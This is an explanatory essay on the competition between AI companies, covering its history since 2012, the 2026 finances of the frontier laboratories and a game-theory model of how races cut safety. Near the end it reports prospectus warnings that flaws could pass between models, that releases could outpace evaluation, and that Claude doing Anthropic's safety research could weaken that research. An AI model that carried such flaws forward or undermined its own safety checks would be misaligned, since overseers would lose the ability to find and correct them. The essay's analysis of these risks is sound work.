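# The Race Between Large Technology Companies to Build Learning Systems, and the Risks That Competition Raises

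## How Google, Facebook and Microsoft came to compete in building learning systems

Since about 2012, a handful of technology companies have competed to build software that learns from data. Google, Facebook (Meta since October 2021) and Microsoft came first, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and xAI have joined them. Their systems rank search results and social-media posts, recognise speech, write programs and hold conversations. The companies compete for customers, researchers and chips. Each gains from being earlier or more capable than its rivals, as well as from building good systems, and writers on the subject call this kind of competition a race.

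Competition normally serves customers well, and in many respects it has done so here. The worry is about what economists call externalities, which are harms that a decision does to people who had no part in it and that the decider does not pay for, such as smoke from a factory chimney. A company that cuts a month from its testing gets the whole benefit of launching a month sooner. If a criminal then uses the product to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss. Courts and angry customers may make the company pay a share of it, and much of the disagreement about competition and safety is about how large that share is.

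### Learning systems and the advantage of size

An ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote. Payroll software, for example, deducts tax at a certain rate because somebody typed in that rate. Nobody has managed to write such rules for telling a cat from a dog in a photograph, since they would have to cover every pose, breed and kind of light. Engineers can avoid writing these rules by building a learning system, which is software whose behaviour they fit to data through training.

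Most learning systems now in use are artificial neural networks. According to Nobel Prize Outreach's *Geoffrey Hinton*, the idea began with the structure of the brain, with nodes that hold different values standing in for neurons. Each connection between two nodes has a number, called a parameter, that sets how strongly one node affects the other. Training starts with random parameters. The computer takes an example, such as a photograph that a person has labelled "cat", calculates the network's answer, measures the error, and changes every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this many millions of times. The resulting model is a long list of fixed numbers and a program that calculates with them.

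WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI* describes ImageNet, a contest in which teams trained models on millions of images in thousands of categories and then used them to classify new images. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, two doctoral students at the University of Toronto, entered a neural network called AlexNet. Their paper with Hinton, their supervisor, reported that the correct label was missing from the network's top five guesses for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

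Engineers train chatbots in much the same way, using text instead of photographs. The computer hides the next word of a passage, the network predicts it, and the computer adjusts the parameters according to the error. The hidden word is the right answer, so nobody has to label anything, and engineers can use much of the text people have put online. They call this first and usually largest stage pretraining, and in later stages they train the model to follow instructions. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the term applies to new models every few months.

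More data helps because a model can learn only what its examples contain, and rare diseases or odd programming errors appear only in very large collections. But a large collection is of little use without a network big enough to absorb it and the compute to train that network. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models. The chips were graphics processors (GPUs), which manufacturers sold to speed up video games. In *Machine Learning*, a podcast on the history of the field, Mitchell interviews Hinton about how early he saw that GPUs suited neural networks perfectly.

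Sutskever, by then a founder of OpenAI, changed his mind between 2016 and 2017 about how much compute matters relative to talent. In February 2016 he wrote to Elon Musk that powerful ideas come from top people and that massive clusters of machines "play a less important role". In June 2017 he attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. OpenAI (2024) published both emails in a selection titled *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. In the later one, Sutskever explained that a large cluster had formerly let a company run many experiments side by side, and a university laboratory could manage without one. Engineers then learned to use hundreds of GPUs for a single experiment, which could be a hundred times bigger than one machine could handle and finish in comparable time. He estimated that the smallest cluster needed to compete had grown ten- to a hundredfold.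 Firms that already owned data centres for other purposes therefore started far ahead, and they could also pay the people who knew how to use them.

### Buying the researchers, 2012 to 2015

The ImageNet result led technology companies to compete for the few people who could produce such results. Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever had incorporated a company, DNNresearch, in 2012, and Hinton put it up for silent auction that December during the field's main conference. According to 3M Inside Angle, a corporate blog rather than a first-hand source, the bidders were Google, Microsoft, the Chinese search company Baidu and DeepMind, then an independent start-up in London. Google won at $44 million, or nearly $15 million for each of the three founders. Fortune's profile of Hinton (2024) also gives the $44 million price. The University of Toronto's *Google acquires U of T neural networks company*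 (2013), which announced the sale in March, says that Google wanted the company for its research on deep neural networks.

Rivals hired prominent researchers and opened laboratories within the year. Braun (2014), a machine-learning researcher and blogger, reported in January 2014 that Facebook had announced at the December conference that Yann LeCun, another veteran of neural networks, would head its research centre. Braun also reported that Amazon had opened a laboratory with offices in Seattle, Berlin and Bangalore, led by a former employee of both Microsoft and Facebook. Andrew Ng, a third prominent researcher, went to Baidu. By the middle of the decade, according to The Economist's *Million-Dollar Babies*, the technology giants were spending billions of dollars a year on deals to expand in AI.

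Sums like these make more sense as moves against rivals than as ordinary recruitment. When Google hires a researcher, it also keeps that person from working for Microsoft. If very few people have a skill, each company has reason to bid more than the work alone is worth to it, and the winning offer raises what everyone else has to pay.

In January 2014, Google bought DeepMind, one of the losing bidders of 2012, for £400 million, according to The Conversation. DeepMind's founders, including Demis Hassabis, wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a person. They also thought such a system could be dangerous. The technology site The Information reported that month that they had made an ethics board a condition of the sale. Google never published the board's membership or decisions, so outsiders could not tell whether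 it ever constrained anything.

Competition also affected the ImageNet scientific contest. Its organisers limited how often a team could try its model on the hidden test images, because a team with unlimited tries can tune the model to those images and report an inflated score. In 2015 they found that researchers at Baidu had exceeded the limit. The Conversation treated the affair as a sign of how much the field had changed since 2012, when few people outside it were paying attention.

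### OpenAI, a competitor that its founders built out of fear of Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message from the court record. Altman thought that almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, after the American programme that built the atomic bomb. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and staff would be paid on the scale of a start-up. Musk replied that evening that it was probably worth a conversation.

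Altman's enduring argument is that somebody will build this technology, and that his group can be trusted with it more than the others can. If both premises hold, it is sensible to found the organisation, even though this adds another competitor. But anyone who distrusts the new organisation can use the same argument to justify competing with it, which gives each side a new reason to hurry.

The later correspondence shows a persistent fear of Google, and of Hassabis in particular. According to Tom's Hardware, Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news. That February he emailed his partners that it is far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them, a rule that pushes everyone who adopts it to move faster. Yet the founders also meant to be careful. Altman's plan of November 2015 included a bylaw requiring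 the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity.

OpenAI announced itself as a nonprofit in December 2015. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk insisted on announcing $1 billion to "avoid sounding hopeless" compared with what Google and Facebook were spending (Fortune, 2024). The nonprofit received much less than $1 billion. In total, it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, according to *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024).

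By mid-2017, OpenAI needed more compute. In July Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, Google's laboratory, had around 100,000 GPUs and Facebook's laboratory had between 15,000 and 20,000. OpenAI had 600. He asked for 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the following year, and would still leave OpenAI with a twentieth of Brain's supply. He was asking for money when he made these estimates of rivals' supply, and outsiders could not check them, but the founders acted on them. They began to negotiate over a for-profit company, but the talks broke down that autumn because Musk wanted control of it. In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He favoured merging it into Tesla, the others refused, and he left the following month. By December he put OpenAI's chance of staying relevant at 0% unless it changed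 dramatically, and he told the others to raise billions of dollars a year immediately or forget it.

Brockman's reply to the January email urged both caution and rapid expansion. He wrote that it does not matter who wins if everyone dies, that OpenAI was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race", and that it should try its best to remain a nonprofit. In the same message he called for custom chips, a massive data centre and growth from about 40 staff at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020. Fourteen months later OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money and pay them a capped return. Its leaders have said they saw no alternative, given the capital they needed.

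OpenAI released most of these emails while defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk, and it chose them to show that he too had wanted a for-profit company. The selection is partisan, but it is still fairly good evidence of what the founders feared, because they wrote to each other years before the dispute reached court.

### Microsoft's bet

In December 2018 Altman told Musk he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft. Until then, OpenAI had been renting machines from Google, the company it existed to counter. *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Scott, 2019) sets out Microsoft's own reasons for considering a deal. It is an email of 12 June from Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, to the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the co-founder Bill Gates. Most of it is an admission that Scott had misjudged the competition.

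Scott had been "highly dismissive" of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain while they were trying to outdo each other at playing games, but he took them more seriously when they applied the same infrastructure to language. His main example was BERT, a language model from Google. Microsoft had the design but still needed about six months to train its own copy of the large version, which has 340 million parameters, because its machines and software were inadequate. Google had already had BERT for at least six months before that, so by the time Microsoft could train the model, Google had spent a year learning to use it in products and moving on to larger ones. Scott saw the effect in Microsoft's tracking of its rivals, where one measure of how well Google Search answered questions had just jumped by 10 percentage points. He had become "very, very worried", and he judged Microsoft to be multiple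 years behind in the scale of its machine learning.

Google's researchers had published how to build BERT, yet one of the world's richest software companies still could not build it quickly. Open publication spread the ideas but not the ability to carry them out, which depended on hardware and on engineers who had done it before.

Nadella replied the same day, copying the finance chief, Amy Hood, that this was a very good email and that it explained "why I want us to do this". In July Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI. The correspondence became public only in 2024, through the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google. Engadget's *Microsoft’s OpenAI partnership was born from Google envy* traces the investment to the alarm in these emails, and Confino (2024), in Fortune, likewise treats the exchange as the start of Microsoft's spending on AI. Both accounts are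 probably a little too simple, because Altman's message shows that the two companies were already talking six months earlier, and Nadella's wording suggests that he had made up his mind before he read Scott's email. The court also released the email with most of its text blacked out. It does establish that worry about a rival's lead was among the reasons Microsoft's leaders gave each other, in private, for one of the decisive investments of the period.

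### ChatGPT and the open contest

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot anyone could use for free, on 30 November 2022. Google had comparable chatbots but had chosen not to release them. Within weeks, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Chatbots threatened Google because it earns most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and a person who gets a direct answer from a chatbot has less reason to look at a page of links.

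Microsoft was a distant second in search and had much more to gain there than to lose. On 7 February 2023 it put an OpenAI model into its search engine, Bing, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at the launch that a race was starting that day. He told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", referring to Google. Google had announced its chatbot Bard the day before. Both products made factual errors in their first demonstrations.

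In April 2023 Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind into one laboratory, Google DeepMind, led by Hassabis. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said one reason for the merger was to make faster progress. The two laboratories had already shared computers, and in 2017 Sutskever had passed on a rumour that Brain's experiments used up everyone's quotas at DeepMind. DeepMind, whose founders had once asked for an ethics board, was now at the centre of Google's effort to catch up with OpenAI.

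People who had left OpenAI also started rival companies. Dario Amodei and other former employees founded Anthropic in 2021, with safety research as its stated purpose. Musk started xAI in March 2023, five years after leaving OpenAI's board.

Meta instead released its Llama models, starting in 2023, as open-weight models, whose trained parameters people may download and run on their own machines. Meta made its money from advertising and sold no access to a chatbot, so giving a model away cost it little revenue and put pressure on the prices of companies that did sell access. It changed course in April 2026 with Muse Spark, whose parameters it did not release. *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (Axios, April 2026) covered the launch. But Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August, is open-weight, as *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched* (Hindustan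 Times, August 2026) reported.

### The companies in late 2026

By October 2026 the competitors are also one another's investors, suppliers and customers. Microsoft holds a large stake in OpenAI and sells its models through the Azure cloud service. Google and Amazon have both invested in Anthropic and rent it compute, although Google's models compete with Anthropic's. Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock, offers models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so Amazon earns money whichever one a customer chooses. These ties soften the rivalry in places, and a company can help fund a rival's next model while rushing to finish its own.

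Four companies released or announced a new leading model within seven weeks in 2026. xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August (9to5Mac, August 2026, *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6, claiming GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5-level intelligence*). OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (AFP, September 2026, *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*). Anthropic unveiled Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September (Reuters, September 2026, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*), and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September (9to5Google, September 2026, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*).

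| Company | Newest model | Main business | Ties to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon (announced September 2026, with restricted access at first) | Advertising, chiefly in search; cloud computing | Owns DeepMind; investor in Anthropic and supplier of its compute |
| Microsoft | Relies mainly on OpenAI's models; trains some of its own | Business software and cloud computing | Large shareholder in OpenAI since its first investment in 2019 |
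| Meta | Muse Glimmer (August 2026, open-weight) | Advertising on social networks | No large stake in another company listed here |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | ChatGPT subscriptions and paid access to its models | Microsoft is an investor; Microsoft and Amazon sell its models |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | Paid access to its Claude models, chiefly for businesses | Google and Amazon are investors and supply compute |
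| Amazon | Nova series; also sells other companies' models | Online retail and cloud computing | Investor in Anthropic; sells OpenAI's models |
| xAI (also SpaceXAI) | Grok 4.6 (August 2026) | The Grok chatbot and the social network X, within Musk's SpaceX | Musk was a founder of OpenAI |

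## What the race costs and what being ahead is worth

Companies in the race spend profits from older businesses, or money from outside investors, on compute and researchers. If the work goes well, it produces a better model, which attracts customers and reassures investors. Their money pays for the next round of development, which usually costs more than the last. A company that misses a round has less to spend on the following one, so its executives have reason to keep up even if they would prefer a slower pace.

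Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon publish financial accounts, but these combine AI with much larger businesses. The fullest description of the cycle inside one AI company is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which Anthropic submitted to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, before its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. This is a prospectus, which must describe a company's finances and risks to possible buyers. A company wants to attract buyers, but they can sue it if it hides something important, so the figures and admissions in a prospectus are fairly reliable and the promises less so.

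### Money for compute

Capital spending is money for buildings and equipment that will last for years. The four largest spenders now put most of it into data centres and the chips inside them, although Amazon's total also includes warehouses. Their quarterly results show that in 2024 Amazon spent about $83 billion, Microsoft $76 billion, Alphabet (Google's parent company) $53 billion and Meta $39 billion, about $250 billion in total. The total rose to about $410 billion in 2025. After the first quarter of 2026, the four planned to spend about $725 billion that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. In July Amazon raised its plan to about $220 billion, as Fortune reported in *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*. Alphabet raised its plan to $195–205 billion, nearly four times its 2024 spending,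 according to SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*.

Profits from advertising and cloud computing used to cover such bills comfortably. Alphabet made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, nearly twice its capital spending that year. For 2026, it plans capital spending of about double that profit, and Google has announced that it will raise $80 billion to help pay for its expansion. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) gave this as a reason Anthropic's commercial lead over OpenAI and xAI could be short-lived.

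Anthropic has no older business to fund it. By the end of September it had raised $141.1 billion in total, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes its share sale on 19 November, which brought in $81.3 billion, as the largest in history. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic has promised to spend $110 billion with Amazon through 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). Critics call such deals circular because part of the investor's money comes back to it as sales.

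### The contest for researchers

Google's purchase of DNNresearch in 2013 worked out to nearly $15 million for each of its three founders. In 2025 Meta, whose Llama models had fallen behind, bid far more for talent. That June it agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new laboratory. Sam Altman said on his brother's podcast that month that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that Altman was exaggerating and that only a few senior people had received offers that large. But The New York Times reported that summer that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, had turned down about $125 million from Meta and then accepted about $250 million over four years.

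The offers to researchers make more sense when compared with the compute budget. Meta's capital spending in 2025 was about $72 billion, so a researcher who found a way to get 1% more out of that equipment would save the company roughly $700 million. Nobody can know in advance which researcher will do this, so a company that can afford it bids for many of them.

Hiring also spreads knowledge, so companies that pay to recruit researchers from their rivals make any lead harder to keep. A researcher who changes employers may leave the files behind but still knows which experiments failed, and that can save the new employer months of work.

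### What a model earns

A good model can change a company's income within weeks. OpenAI started 2026 slowly, but its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose by 35% in less than two months after it launched GPT-5.6 in July. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, takes these numbers from a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources. Anthropic grew faster still, from $41 million in revenue in all of 2023 to $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

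Selling access to a finished model is very profitable. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) works out that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.3 billion. It therefore kept about 85 cents of each dollar before other costs, up from 12 cents a year earlier. But it spent at least $5.9 billion of its $8.95 billion compute bill on training, research and its own use of Claude.

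On these numbers, Anthropic could make an enormous profit if it stopped developing new models, for as long as customers kept buying the old ones. It keeps spending on new models because it expects customers to leave if it stops.

### Where the cycle can break

Anthropic has to order compute 12–18 months in advance, so each contract is a bet on demand for a model that nobody has trained yet. By early November it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Published totals differ, partly because some writers leave out contracts that Anthropic can cancel. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* gives at least $417 billion since late 2025, and says that cancellable and planned contracts could nearly double that total.

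The payment dates matter more than the total. About $69.8 billion falls due in the year from October 2026, as CNN Chile reports, and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year. If revenue stopped growing, the payments due in that first year would slightly exceed it. The company held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before the share sale, so it isn't close to running out of money. But even if it received all $81.3 billion from the sale and spent that and its existing cash on these commitments, it would still need more than $230 billion to meet them by the end of 2030.

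The companies are also short of chips and electricity. Anthropic says demand for its models has consistently exceeded its available compute. In the third quarter it bought $5 billion of short-term compute, which costs much more than capacity under its long contracts. That purchase was the main reason for its operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. One of its short-term suppliers is SpaceX, which owns xAI. Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) puts the price at about $3.1 billion a month, under a contract that Anthropic can leave from early 2027 with 90 days' notice.

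Chips need power and a building to house them. Satya Nadella said in a podcast interview in late 2025 that Microsoft risked having chips in storage that it could not plug in. The largest AI data centre in operation, xAI's Colossus 2, has a capacity of about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. That is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and utilities take years to add supply on this scale.

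Meanwhile, the price of processing text with AI fell by 97%, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in late 2026, according to Morningstar, an investment research firm. Yeni Şafak also reports that OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July and that Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September. Anthropic says that its September releases were also more efficient and preserved its margins. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, argues that even a 90% price cut would not shrink total spending on AI if use kept growing at its current pace. But the contracts for compute do not shrink if that growth slows.

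Customers have made no comparable commitments. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) point out in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* that five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers can reduce or cancel their spending at any time. Meta and Microsoft, both very large customers, have been pushing their staff to use tools built in-house. This mismatch between long-term obligations and short-term sales puts pressure on release dates, because a company that owes billions for compute next year needs a model good enough to attract the demand to use that compute.

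### How long a lead lasts

Companies used to hold the lead for longer. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, held first place on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, from that May until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in March 2024. In September 2026 the top position changed within weeks. Artificial Analysis, which runs new models through a fixed set of tests, announced version 4.3 of its index on 7 September with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 points. By the end of the month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, led with 58. Two episodes on different measures do not establish a rate, but Yeni Şafak also reports that neither Anthropic, OpenAI nor Google has kept the lead for long. It also cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best closed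 ones by only about four months.

Anthropic's income depends heavily on new releases. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of its revenue in its latest reported quarter, according to Yeni Şafak. Willison reproduces data that allow a rough check, a July 2026 breakdown from Ramp, which issues payment cards to businesses. In it, ten Claude models account for 63% of Ramp customers' spending on Anthropic's models. Three models from autumn 2025 accounted for only 3 percentage points of that. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, both released in February, accounted for another 15 and turned six months old in August. Depending on how those two are counted, models under six months old took between 71% and 95% of the spending on the ten, so the 80% figure is plausible.

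If Anthropic skipped a release, it would lose only the spending that customers moved to a rival or stopped altogether. That would be less than 80% of its revenue, because many of the customers who move to each new Claude model would otherwise keep paying for the old one.

### What a three-month delay costs

An example with invented numbers shows how large that loss can be. A company plans to release a model on 1 January. The model will earn $1 billion a month until rivals release better ones on 1 July, then $250 million a month for the rest of the year. That makes $6 billion in the first half of the year and $1.5 billion in the second, so 80% of the year's $7.5 billion arrives in the first six months.

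In December the company's safety team asks for three more months of testing. If the company agrees and releases the model on 1 April, it has only three months before its rivals' models arrive, and it earns $3 billion from the new model by then instead of $6 billion. The previous model makes up $1.05 billion of the difference. Some customers stay with it during the delay, so it earns $600 million a month for those three months instead of $250 million.

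| | On schedule | Three months late, rivals on time | Everyone three months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months among the best models | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Revenue in those months | $6 billion | $3 billion | $6 billion |
| Revenue in the six months after | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Extra revenue from the old model | none | $1.05 billion | left out |
| Total | $7.5 billion | $5.55 billion | $7.5 billion, three months later |

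The delay costs $1.95 billion, or 26% of planned revenue. The effect on profit is proportionally larger because the company has already committed to paying for the compute. If its costs are $6.5 billion either way, a profit of $1 billion becomes a loss of $950 million.

If every rival also waited three months, the company would receive the same $7.5 billion three months later. At an interest rate of 8% a year, that delay would cost about $150 million, a thirteenth of the cost of waiting alone. Nearly all of the loss from waiting alone therefore comes from the rivals not waiting, and very little comes from the testing itself.

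The result depends heavily on what customers do afterwards. In the example, they come back as soon as the company has a good model again. If 5% of them never return, each later model earns $375 million less. With a new model every six months, the company loses another $2.25 billion over three years, more than the original delay cost.

Anthropic warned investors that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals without "similar constraints", as Yeni Şafak quotes the prospectus. Companies list almost anything that might go wrong in these documents, and Anthropic listed 88 risks over 93 pages, so this warning is weak evidence of how large the effect is. But it shows that a company whose stated purpose is safety expects careful work to put it at a competitive disadvantage.

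Anthropic's managers have some freedom to delay a model. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must by law consider the people its conduct affects as well as its shareholders' financial interests. The seven founders also control a company that holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so shareholders who object to a delay cannot easily outvote them. Within two weeks of the share sale, Anthropic postponed its next model by at least six weeks, a delay that Dario Amodei called "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). But the founders cannot use their votes to keep customers from leaving.

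### Does a lead compound?

The worked example leaves open whether a company that gets ahead tends to get further ahead. People who think so usually point to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do more of that research. Anthropic made this argument to investors in its amended prospectus of 2 November, writing that each version of Claude helps to build the next and that its internal use is "continuously accelerating our pace of development". Rai gives the supporting figures in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Since April, Anthropic's own use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, has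 exceeded its staff costs, excluding pay in shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the whole prospectus as a plan to achieve recursive self-improvement, with a claim that the business will lose to rivals if the plan fails.

The amount of code written is a poor measure of research progress, because when code is easier to produce, engineers write some that they would not have bothered with before. OpenAI also uses its own models for research. If both companies speed up equally, neither gains time on the other, but the lead can still become more valuable. Suppose one company is three months ahead and capability doubles every year on some agreed measure. The leader's model is then 2^(3/12), or about 1.19, times as capable as its rival's. If automated research shortens the doubling time to three months, the same lead makes it twice as capable. The rival still reaches each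 level three months later, but much may happen in that time. The lead itself lengthens only if the leader has something that the follower does not get on reaching the same level, such as a larger share of the world's chips.

Customers' habits could also make a lead last. A business that has written its software around Claude and trained its staff to use it has to redo some of that work if it switches. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning customers from a year earlier now spend around nine times as much. Financial Express reported that more than half of Anthropic's larger customers use both its platform for programmers and at least one of its own applications, up from about 30% at the end of 2025. But these figures come from a period when businesses everywhere were using far more AI, so they don't show how many customers would stay if a rival's model were clearly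 better for a year.

The third quarter of 2026 offers some evidence against both arguments. Anthropic's use of Claude rose more than 250-fold between January and September, yet the company's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 145% to about 45%. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to models that users disliked and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra, and expects growth to pick up again. Hindustan Times reports that daily use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, rose tenfold from early August. If Anthropic's advantage compounded, it should have been harder to lose while the company was using its models so much more. But one quarter is a short time, and a shortage of compute may also have held Anthropic back.

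The longer history also suggests that leads are fragile. By Ilya Sutskever's estimate, Google Brain had vastly more GPUs than OpenAI in 2017, yet five years later ChatGPT alarmed Google's management. OpenAI needed Microsoft's money to build it, but Google's advantage in compute had not become insurmountable. The main reason to think the next few years might be different is that the models of that time could contribute little to research.

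Rivals can also copy from the leader. Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, and Mint thinks these probably include AI companies training their own models on Claude's answers. The Chinese company Moonshot sells Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models processed more than half of the text traffic in August, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of customers' spending there. This suggests that models are becoming interchangeable for routine work, while customers still pay extra for the hardest tasks, where being a few months ahead matters.

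A company that believes leads compound will see a three-month delay as a permanent loss, and the pressure to hurry will grow as it gets closer to a system that can do most research by itself. A company well ahead could use some of its lead for safety work, but one with a rival close behind could not. The pressure is lower if models are interchangeable, because a company that falls behind can recover with its next release. But it never stops, because an ageing model has to compete on price with free ones. Low prices also leave less money for safety work that customers do not see.

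The second description fits the evidence so far better, but the first may still govern what companies do, because executives act on what they expect. The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported on 19 September that Anthropic was weighing a launch to counter OpenAI's momentum, a week after Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down. Opus 5.5 came out three days after the report. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company warned in its prospectus that it might pass on flaws from one model to the next, and that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that Claude already does a growing part of Anthropic's safety research, so a flaw in Claude could also weaken the research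 meant to find it.

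## A simple model of how a race lowers safety

In the example of the three-month delay, waiting alone cost the company $1.95 billion. Hurrying could cost it more if its system then caused a disaster that ruined the company along with everyone else. A company that fears both losses will take some care even in a race. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much care it will take. Later economists have extended and disputed the model. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute first issued the paper as a report, and *AI and Society* published it in 2016.

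### The rules

Several teams compete to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so any increase in safety lowers its score by the same amount. The team with the highest score wins, and the others never finish their AI.

The winner's safety level is also the probability that no disaster follows, so if the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity", a number from 0 to 1. A team with enmity 0 values a rival's safe win as much as its own, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

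Lost income raises enmity just as hatred does. In the delay example, the company that released its model late earned $5.55 billion instead of $7.5 billion, or 74% of what it would have earned on time. If a disaster would have left it with nothing, its enmity was 0.26. A company that expects a lead to compound has more to lose by coming second, so its enmity is higher.

### How much safety a lead buys

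In one example, two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 1. If both choose complete safety, the leader wins and the follower gets nothing. The follower can overtake by cutting its safety to just under 0.8, which gives it almost an 80% chance of success. The leader then cuts its own safety just enough to get back in front, the follower cuts again, and so on until the follower has no safety left to cut. The leader can then stay in front with a safety level of 0.2, the size of its lead, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster.

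With lower enmity, the cutting stops sooner, because the follower gets something from a rival's safe victory and risks losing it by overtaking. Let s be the leader's safety and d its lead. If the follower stays behind, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), the chance that the leader succeeds times what that success is worth to the follower. To overtake, the follower has to choose a safety level just below s − d, which is then its own chance of success. Overtaking therefore pays if

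s − d > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e.

The leader can raise its safety to d/e, or to 1 if d/e is larger than 1, before the follower gains by overtaking. The follower sets its safety at s − d, which puts it right behind the leader, so the leader would lose if it took any more care. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula in their paper without the intermediate steps.

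| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.77 | 23% |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

A close race is therefore much more dangerous than one with a clear leader. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) similarly finds that a developer with a large enough subsidy can afford both to win and to be very safe.

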